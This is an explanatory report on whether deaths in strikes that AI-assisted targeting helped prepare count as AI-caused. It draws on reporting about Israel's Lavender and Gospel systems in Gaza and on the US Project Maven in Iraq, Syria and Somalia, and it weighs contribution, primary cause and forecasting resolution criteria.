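# Whether deaths from AI-assisted military targeting count as AI-caused casualties

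## How software takes part in a strike, and what it means to count a death

In AI-assisted military targeting, armed forces use artificial intelligence to help find, identify and choose the people and objects they attack. The software sorts satellite images, intercepted messages and phone records faster than analysts can, and some of it proposes targets to the officers who order strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, covers such uses in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

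The strikes that this software helped to prepare may have killed hundreds or thousands of people. There is no official count, and according to the Milwaukee Independent, no government agency, international watchdog or industry group keeps a public database of deaths attributable to AI. Forecasters tend to discuss the first AI disaster with 100 deaths as still to come. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is a play-money betting market on an AI incident that kills 100 people or does equivalent damage. In October 2025, its traders put the chance of such an incident at 8% by the end of that year and 71% by the end of 2030. The 8% estimate would have been far too low if they had expected deaths from AI-assisted strikes to count.

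The way the technology arrived may be part of the reason. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons to doubt that military AI could serve as a "warning shot", meaning an event that shocks governments into restraining AI. Much of the use is classified, the rollout took years, and a military that gains from AI wants more of it. The rest of the reason lies in definitions, which depend on what the software does in a strike.

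### From data to damage assessment

Military doctrines divide the work differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing its effect. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. A finer-grained guide is Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional strike that this monitoring group built from technologies which, by its account, advanced militaries already use. ("Kill chain" is military jargon for the sequence that runs from spotting a target to hitting it.)

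Data collection comes before anyone has a particular target in mind. Satellites, phone networks, social media and street cameras supply the data, and software filters and stores it. People decide which town to watch and whose systems to break into. In the story, the army has hacked the city's cameras. A faulty sensor or a mislabelled record at this stage can cause errors in all the later work that relies on it.

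Detection is the search for something unusual. The army's algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag twelve sites in one month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Staff then draw a "geofence" around the building, and software logs every phone that enters. Ordinary changes in the landscape can also trigger flags, and an analyst still has to judge which flags deserve attention.

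The next step is identification. A phone enters the fenced area and sends a text, which software intercepts and translates. The words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The software uses telecoms registration data to match the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo.

Target nomination is the step at which a person, building or vehicle is first put forward for attack. In the story, a program gives every resident a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of belonging to the opposing army, and classifies anyone at seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven, based on some posts he shared, the proportion of his online contacts who serve in that army, six phone calls and three trips near a base. Somebody chose the cut-off of seven long before the strike and far from it. A cut-off of six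 would have produced more nominations from the same evidence, so that person's decision affects who is nominated.

Human approval is the step at which a person accepts or rejects the nomination. The analyst has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. Commanders quickly sign off on the report and send a surveillance drone. The drone's software labels four figures loading crates as military-aged males from their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike before the trucks leave. Approval here consists of several decisions by several people, each based on an earlier output. If the translation, the phone match, the risk score and the image label were each right nine times in ten, and their errors were unrelated, all four would be right only about two times in three.

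Blanchard and Bruun describe software used for the attack itself, which tracks the target's location and shows which weapons are available. Some commentators also hope AI can improve estimates of civilian damage before a strike, in which case the same kind of tools would prevent some deaths. An officer gives the order and, unless the weapon is autonomous, a person fires it.

After a strike, AI can also help estimate the damage. People decide whether to strike again and whether to investigate reports of civilian deaths. An earlier error can go uncorrected at this stage. If nobody checks a label such as "military-aged male" before it enters the report, a dead civilian may be recorded as a dead fighter.

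### Decision support, autonomous weapons and terminal guidance

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to strike to a person. For example, a program might compare people's phone and movement records with those of suspected fighters and give an analyst a list of names. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from such a system indirect, because a false identification causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it.

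An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines these weapons as ones in which sensor readings trigger the attack when they fit a general target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar, is an early example. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) dates its deployment to the late 1980s.

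The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons also covers landmines, which are fully autonomous but contain no AI. Autonomy and AI are therefore separate properties, and an air strike on a target that software recommended can involve a great deal of AI without any autonomy.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. For example, a pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on course when jamming cuts the radio link. The ICRC does not consider "locking on" to a pre-defined target enough to make a weapon autonomous, and its definition also excludes decision-support systems.

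Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who picked the individual target. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, describes such a weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The weapon stays in this category even if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. According to a machine-generated UN transcript of a September 2026 session, the group's chair clarified that a weapon that picks its own targets from within a class also stays in the category, but that a particular formation soldiers have singled out themselves is a different case.

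The chair also recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. This makes it awkward to classify a death. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. The same model of launcher could kill one person after an operator's decision and another without one. For counting deaths, the mode in use at the time is more informative than the type of weapon.

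Diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons but have not yet agreed on binding rules. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have been used only in select instances. If so, most of the deaths at issue probably followed a human decision informed by software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to definitions that leave out such software, because a system that advises commanders can shape a lethal decision without executing it. They would extend stricter oversight to any system in which modern AI methods contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force.

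### What "a human approved it" can mean

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Blanchard and Bruun warn that, at worst, the human becomes a passive approver of whatever the system recommends. They add that the danger can come from the system's design as well as from a careless user.

Time is the easiest part of a review to measure. At three minutes each, the analyst in Airwars' story could get through 20 nominations in an hour. At the roughly 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name from the Lavender system in Gaza, the analyst could get through 180. Armies often want the faster pace. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype tested in Estonia in 2025 with the promise of cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch's lawyers argue that an army that creates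 its own time pressure should not be able to use that pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions.

A longer review is not always a better one. Human Rights Watch lists training, information and procedures alongside time as conditions for real judgement, and notes that an unreliable inference may look the same on the screen as a sound one. An analyst could spend an hour on a summary and never see the message that software mistranslated, while a quick approval may be sound if colleagues spent weeks establishing what the building was. It is more useful to find out whether the reviewer could see the evidence and was in a position to say no, because approval alone doesn't establish either.

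### Contribution, primary cause and the kind of event

People who disagree about whether a death was "caused by AI" are often answering different questions.

AI contributed to a death if, as a matter of fact, an AI system's output played a part in the events that led to it. The part may be large, as when software nominates the target, or slight, as when it translates one message among many. AI can contribute without being a but-for cause, a factor without which the death would not have happened, since analysts might have found the same building unaided a day later. Secrecy usually makes AI's part hard to establish. In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote of one mistaken strike that he had no idea what had happened and would probably never know. Because targeting errors are nothing new, as he noted, a wrong target does not prove that AI was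 involved.

Deciding whether AI was the primary cause of a death means judging which factor mattered most or which carries the fault. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* counts deaths only if an AI system was their primary cause, which its rules explain in terms of legal or moral fault. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, and the ICRC's position paper holds that a human always makes the decision to launch, even with an autonomous weapon. On a strictly legal reading, then, AI would almost never be the primary cause of a death in war, however much the software contributed. Moral fault is a looser test, but the fault need not fall on the software either. An analyst with 20 seconds per name may bear little of it, and much of the rest falls on whoever set that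 pace.

Whether the death counts depends on what the forecast, database or law was built to track. An incident database catalogues events in which an AI system allegedly or demonstrably contributed to harm, though the exact definition varies by database. A forecast question is a question about the future with written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding whether the event happened. For example, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) opened a question on AI safety on the forecasting site Metaculus, which closed at the end of 2024 and resolved No two weeks later. A legal threshold is the number of deaths or amount of damage at which a law treats an event as a disaster.

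Different tests for an AI-caused death can give different answers about the same case. Suppose software correctly identifies an ammunition truck, an officer orders the strike after a careful review, and the driver dies. AI contributed to the death, and perhaps nobody would have found the truck without it. But a forecaster concerned with malfunctions would not count the driver, because a malfunction is behaviour that a system's operators did not intend or expect. Now suppose an autonomous weapon with AI image recognition misclassifies a tractor as a tank and kills one farmer. Many people would call AI the primary cause of that death. An incident database might well record it, but a single death would be 99 short of a threshold of 100.

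Forecasters disagree on whether military deaths count as AI-caused. A Metaculus question about 100 deaths before 2032 requires an AI malfunction, so deaths from a strike that went as planned would not count. Under a Manifold market on whether people will blame AI for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, a trader linked to a news report on AI weapons in Ukraine and suggested that such weapons could meet that threshold.

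## Gaza: target recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence officers have since anonymously described how software proposed people and buildings for the air force to bomb. The Israeli military rejects much of their account. The officers and the military agree that people ordered the strikes, which makes the tools decision-support systems, but disagree about how much those people decided for themselves.

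### What each tool does

Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to, or be close to, an armed group such as the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview about their research on Lavender, lists the inputs as phone locations, communications data, camera and drone footage, satellite images, payments and family ties. Officers choose a cut-off score, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

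The scores come from positive-unlabelled learning. The program starts with a small group of people whom the army has confirmed as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, so the program has no confirmed civilians to learn from. It looks for characteristics that the known militants share and gives high scores to people who resemble them. A technical and legal review of four Israeli tools by Human Rights Watch (2024) drew on a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division. Human Rights Watch believes the officer was describing Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

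A 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses. War forces many civilians to change both, so such changes probably became less informative once the bombing started.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends structures as targets. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that the system's algorithms go through intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets the recommendations, and those that are approved go into a "target bank". According to Human Rights Watch, the system's target lists also include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock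 the population into pressuring Hamas. Much less is known about how the Gospel works than about how Lavender does.

A third tool, called "Where's Daddy?", tracks mobile phones and alerts a targeting officer when a marked person arrives at a particular place, often the family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not establish how it works. The organisation considers phone location too imprecise for this use, and a phone can pass to someone else.

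Officers described using the tools together. After Lavender nominated a man and an officer checked the nomination, the man's name went into the tracking program, which sent an alert when his phone reached his family's house. Another program, Fire Factory, helps plan air strikes. The research institute IEMed (2025) dates Fire Factory's first combat use to 2021.

### What six officers described

Abraham (2024) revealed the existence of Lavender in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister outlet Local Call. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham about their own work with AI-generated targets. The Guardian published *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) at the same time. Its account of Lavender relies on the same six interviews, which Abraham had shared with the newspaper, so it does not independently confirm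 Abraham's.

Four of the officers said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the total kept changing with the cut-off. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. B. said that on days when high-scoring targets ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores.

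At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved its sweeping use. From that point, Abraham reported, officers were to treat a Lavender nomination essentially as an order and were not required to look at the intelligence behind it.

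The only remaining check for junior targets was to confirm that the person was a man. The army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed wings have no female members. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and told Abraham of having "zero added value as a human" except as a rubber stamp. The check could not detect when Lavender had marked a man in error. The officers knew that Lavender had wrongly marked relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

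Some of the officers defended the method. B. trusted statistics more than the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer thought a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person.

Two officers also said that in the first weeks the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that it several times permitted more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. Three officers said the air force used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save the more expensive guided ones. An unguided bomb typically brought down the whole house.

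### What the 10% error rate implies

If the 10 per cent error rate from the manual check held for the whole list of 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. The rate can be applied to the list because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, and so measured the share of selections that were wrong. But the sample was small. If it contained 300 names, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the number of people wrongly marked could be between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. The error rate would probably also rise whenever officers lowered the cut-off.

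It is also unclear what the staff counted as a correct selection. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, the 90% includes some civilians. The size of the list gives some reason to suspect this. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, while prewar American and Israeli estimates cited by the Guardian put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, so the comparison is weak evidence.

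The 3,700 figure is a count of names on a list, so it cannot be used as a death toll. The army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked. One officer, C., said that whenever a strike fell through, there were "another 36,000 waiting." Some of the 3,700 may have survived the war, while thousands of people with low scores may have died because they lived with or near someone with a high score.

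The error rate is a poor measure of civilian deaths, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten strikes each kill one marked man and ten civilians in the same house, and nine of the ten marked men are militants. The strikes kill 110 people, of whom 101 are civilians: the wrongly marked man, the ten people who died with him, and the 90 who died beside the nine militants. Perfect identification would have prevented 11 of these civilian deaths, but the other 90 resulted from the decision to bomb the militants at home.

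### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published their fullest account of these systems in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. The IDF rejects as "completely false" the claims that the systems use AI to select targets autonomously and that the army uses them to strike in breach of international law. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. According to the IDF, Lavender is not a list of militants whom the army may attack, and being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. The IDF says the Gospel suggests objects that deserve an analyst's attention, and the analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion.

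By the IDF's account, the software's output goes to a trained analyst, who identifies the target. An authorised intelligence officer then approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike, and do not allow the army to approve strikes by category. The IDF says the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error, and it told the Washington Post that, if anything, they had reduced collateral damage.

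In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described unguided bombs as standard weaponry that trained pilots release at a calculated point to achieve high precision, and said the clear majority of its munitions were guided. It said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians and using those civilians as human shields. The six officers partly agreed with this last point, but said the army had routinely chosen to bomb suspected militants in houses where there was no military activity.

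Nobody disputes that Lavender and the Gospel combine intelligence on people and places in Gaza, or that analysts used them to help find targets. The IDF once advertised the Gospel's speed, in a statement quoted by Dawn that the system allows automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary that compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

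The dispute is over whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, whether analysts really examined each nomination, and whether commanders applied fixed limits on civilian deaths. The IDF denies that Lavender predicts who is a militant, but this is hard to reconcile with the lecture in which Unit 8200's head of AI said of a tool, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The denial could still be accurate if the lecture was about a different system.

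On the other two points, the sides are partly addressing different questions. Most of the IDF's statement concerns what its directives require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. A directive requiring an independent review does not show that one took place. The officers are the better source on practice, since they were there and had little to gain from describing their own part. Their evidence is weaker because they are anonymous and one journalist collected all the interviews. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

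More soldiers have since come forward. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, is based on interviews with 24 of them, most of them intelligence officers. The soldiers described calculating how many civilians a strike would probably kill before clearing it, and in many cases the intended target turned out not to be there. The film adds witnesses but is not completely independent of the earlier investigations, because Abraham again conducted interviews and some of the testimony had already appeared in those investigations.

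### How many people died in strikes that software recommended

Nobody appears to have published an estimate. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2024 that it had not been possible to document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Abraham's sources said that thousands of people, most of them women, children or others not involved in the fighting, had died because of Lavender's decisions. The sources knew the operation from the inside, but their statement is an impression of scale rather than a count.

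The overall toll is better established. The Gaza Health Ministry had counted more than 72,000 dead by February 2026, according to Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). Daniel notes that Israeli military officials had long disputed the ministry's numbers but reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 that January. By September the figure was above 73,000, according to Internazionale's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026). These totals cover the whole campaign, including shelling and ground fighting, and do not separate deaths by how the targets were identified.

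In the first month, more than half of the dead, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families, an average of about 4.6 deaths per family. That pattern fits the bombing of homes that the officers described, but it does not show that Lavender supplied the targets. The Gospel also listed family homes, and the air force bombed senior commanders whom analysts could have found without either program.

The officers gave conflicting accounts of when the strikes on junior militants took place. Abraham's sources said that the army decided to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war. But an officer called E. said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. Another source said that tens of thousands of Lavender's names went into the tracking programs a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is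 right, most of these strikes came before the wholesale approval, and the headline figures may overstate Lavender's part in them.

The investigation describes three strikes in detail, all aimed at senior commanders. On 17 October 2023 the air force bombed Al-Bureij refugee camp to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. A source said the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths. A paramedic counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day, and residents went on digging for five days. On 2 December a strike on Shuja'iya, aimed at the battalion commander Wisam Farhat, killed dozens of people, according to the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem. B. said the army had expected to kill more than 100. Later that month a strike in Rafah, aimed at the brigade commander Mohammed Shabaneh, killed "dozens of civilians", according to another source.

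Abraham does not report that Lavender nominated any of these three men. Israel had tracked senior commanders individually in earlier wars, but it built Lavender to find junior members it did not know about. The strikes with the most detailed public record are therefore poor evidence of what Lavender did. Lavender's role was reportedly largest in the strikes on junior militants, but the investigation names no victims of those strikes.

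Outside bodies have not closed this gap. In April 2024 UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, condemned the use of Lavender and the Gospel. OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024) summarises their statement as linking the attacks to increased civilian casualties, but the title of the UN press release refers to "purported AI". Abraham and Szor note that a UN commission has since described Israel's conduct in Gaza as genocide. That judgement is about the campaign and does not depend on what any one program did.

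Commercial technology makes attribution harder still. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites a report that lists IBM, Amazon, Google, Palantir, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise among the companies whose services facilitate Israel's actions. A cloud service might store the phone records used to nominate a target, or it might only process payroll. To connect a company's product to a particular death, investigators would have to know which data and software the analyst used that day.

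An estimate would need the army's records of each strike and the names of the people who died in it. The army would have to disclose which tool or person first proposed the target, the target's score and the cut-off on that date, what the analyst looked at, the expected number of civilian deaths, and the time and place of the attack. Researchers could then match the strikes to the names of the dead. The army presumably holds most of the strike records, though nobody outside it knows how complete they are. Even a perfect match would only give the number of deaths to which the software contributed. To work out how many people would otherwise have lived, researchers would also need to know what the army would have bombed without the software.

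### What the software added and what commanders decided

The software most clearly contributed by increasing the number of targets. Thirty-five days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. In the whole 51-day war of 2014 it attacked less than half as many, fewer than 150 a day. Not all of the 15,000 came from AI, and RUSI describes a military targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. But B. said the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. Without some automated method, it is hard to see how analysts could have named tens of thousands of them within weeks.

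Software also contributed errors, both in identifying people and in estimating civilian harm. The tracking program could follow a phone to the wrong man. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose this way, when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Abraham reported that other software miscalculated how many civilians were in each house. Human Rights Watch found data that the military had posted online, apparently by accident, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. If an estimate of civilian harm was too low, a commander could unknowingly approve a strike that broke the army's own limit.

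Commanders' decisions determined the number of deaths per target. They treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target regardless of rank, where earlier practice had reserved strikes on family homes for senior figures. They chose the cut-off, accepted an error rate of about 10%, and reduced the review to checking the target's sex. They also chose unguided bombs, and officers did not always confirm that the target was at home before the strike.

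The same list of names could lead to very different numbers of deaths, depending on how many civilian deaths the army allowed per strike. B. recalled that the limit was 15 in the first week, though at the very start officers hardly considered civilian harm. It then fell to five and later rose again. At five, B. said, attacks became very difficult because the army could not bomb a house if the whole family was in it. A thousand strikes with a limit of five allow for at most 5,000 expected civilian deaths, compared with 20,000 with a limit of 20.

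Other armed forces have set the limit much lower. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the limit on civilian deaths was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that an army cannot set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets and assume that each strike will be proportionate.

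The two sets of causes overlap because the software also made some policies easier to choose. Officers said that the army bombed people at home partly because its surveillance systems could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house. Abraham told Screen Daily that Israel had mapped every home before the war and that strikes on families were "a feature of how the system works". A fixed limit on civilian deaths also saved time, which was useful only because there were so many names to get through.

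Ben Daniel gives the software the largest role, arguing that Israel's leaders wanted mass destruction from the start and that AI provided the means and made the destruction look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. But one of Ben Daniel's own examples casts some doubt on the software's importance. About two days into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. When Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed much of Gaza without any target list, in which case some of the people killed in strikes that software recommended would have died anyway.

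## Iraq, Syria and Somalia: American strikes supported by Project Maven

Israeli officers described in detail the software used in Gaza, but nobody has traced a named victim's death to it. In the American cases, researchers can name three men who died in strikes that AI may have helped to prepare, and can give the dates and places. But the US military has said little about the software and has contradicted itself about one of the strikes.

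### How Maven works and when it arrived

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known programme for using AI in intelligence and targeting. It began in April 2017 with the narrow task of searching drone video, because American drones were recording more footage than people could watch. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson gives the example of five people who watched a screen all day and still missed a lot. Manson is a Bloomberg reporter, and much of what outsiders know about Maven comes from her book about it.

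Maven's original method is computer vision, in which software learns from labelled pictures to recognise kinds of objects and then marks them on a screen. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. The first version assessed each frame of video separately and often recognised an object in one frame but not in the next, so its markers flickered. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that even the marker's shape mattered, because a solid blob could hide a weapon on someone's shoulder.

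The Maven Smart System, a later platform, combines these detections with other intelligence on a digital map. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built it after staff protests led Google to give up its Maven contract. It draws on about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals. It also identifies the aircraft closest to a target and the weapons that aircraft carries. A targeting officer might see a detected vehicle, radio traffic from the same spot and a suitable aircraft on one screen.

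Maven is a decision-support system because a person still makes the final decision to strike, but people do less than before. Using reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson counted six points in the decision cycle where a person took part. With the Smart System, computers replaced people at three of them and left a person only supervising at one. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) cites an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

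*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept, reports that the software reached Somalia and the war in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Afghanistan followed in 2018. From 2022, American officers used Maven to find possible Russian targets for Ukraine, passing on 267 on the busiest day. The US military also used the Smart System in its 2026 war with Iran.

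The software contributed less at first than readers might infer from these dates. Special operators in Somalia found the early algorithms useless and disconnected them. They tried again after a Maven contractor came to work beside them, but more than half of the detections were still wrong. Accuracy also depended on the landscape. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

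### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In January 2024 a drone attack killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The US responded on the night of 2 February with strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One missile destroyed a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing next to it.

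Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), said that AI had helped to find the targets. Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called this the strongest known confirmation of such use by the US military. Two years later, a joint investigation connected the interview to al-Rawi's death. Its results appeared in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). The official statements are hard to fit together:

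| Date | Speaker or document | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Moore, to Bloomberg News | Machine learning helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes |
| December 2024 | Report by the US-led task force against Islamic State | Two civilian deaths "more likely than not" resulted from US action near al-Qaim and al-Mayadeen, in Syria |
| January 2025 | Letter from an Air Force general to al-Rawi's brother | Condolences, with no account of the strike |
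| July 2025 | Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties | One man, a civilian, died in the strike in Iraq |
| March 2026 | Centcom spokesperson | "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process" |
| March 2026 | The same spokesperson | "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore described |

Both answers from 2026 could be true. If the investigators' file did not record which software the analysts used, it would contain no indication of AI whether or not they used Maven. The first answer would then be little evidence that Maven was not used.

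The second answer is odd because Centcom itself announced the night's 85 targets, and Airwars lists al-Qaim among the strikes the US declared. One possible explanation is that the aircraft also hit a few "dynamic targets", which an unnamed American official said had appeared as the mission began. Maven might not have helped find those. Moore said that the algorithms helped to find potential targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step. Maven probably contributed to the strike that killed al-Rawi, but nobody has proved it.

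Proof that Maven contributed would not show that the software had made a mistake. It may have correctly found a military target near al-Rawi. Local people told Reuters that armed groups stored many weapons in the neighbourhood, and Centcom said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in their estimate of civilian harm. There was also some doubt about whether al-Rawi was a civilian, because one source had listed him among a militia's dead. Airwars included him only in its upper estimate of civilian deaths, but the military later accepted that he was a civilian.

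### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, told NPR (2023) that two friends were driving him home from an olive press by the shortest route, which went through the village, and that they knew nothing about the raid. American air strikes killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

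General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and come towards the American forces. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

Manson's book first made Maven's part in the attack public in 2026. As Shabibi retells it, most of the surveillance focused on the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

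If this account is right, Barisha is the clearest known case of AI contributing to deaths in an American strike. The detection brought the van to the commander's attention, although the observers might have noticed it a minute later as it came closer. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but people had to judge whether its occupants were hostile. The account depends on one book. *Point, click, destroy* also reports that Maven was used in the raid, but it is a review of that book and so cannot confirm the account independently.

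### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual strikes cannot show whether AI raises or lowers the overall number of civilian deaths. To study this, Shabibi compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. The data came from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. The first three rows below come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is the second row divided by the first.

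| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher rate accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153. With so few strikes, this difference could easily be due to chance.

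The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts at least 91 civilian deaths in the whole campaign since 2007, including only incidents that the US has confirmed or for which the reporting is at least fair. Shabibi's analysis counts 104 in two periods alone, so it probably includes incidents with weaker evidence. The US military had confirmed only five civilian deaths in the same campaign.

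A larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that commanders could now attack anyone they deemed a member of the insurgent group al-Shabaab, and that the person no longer had to pose a threat to the United States. Officers lower in the chain of command could also now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. These changes could have increased civilian deaths without any new software.

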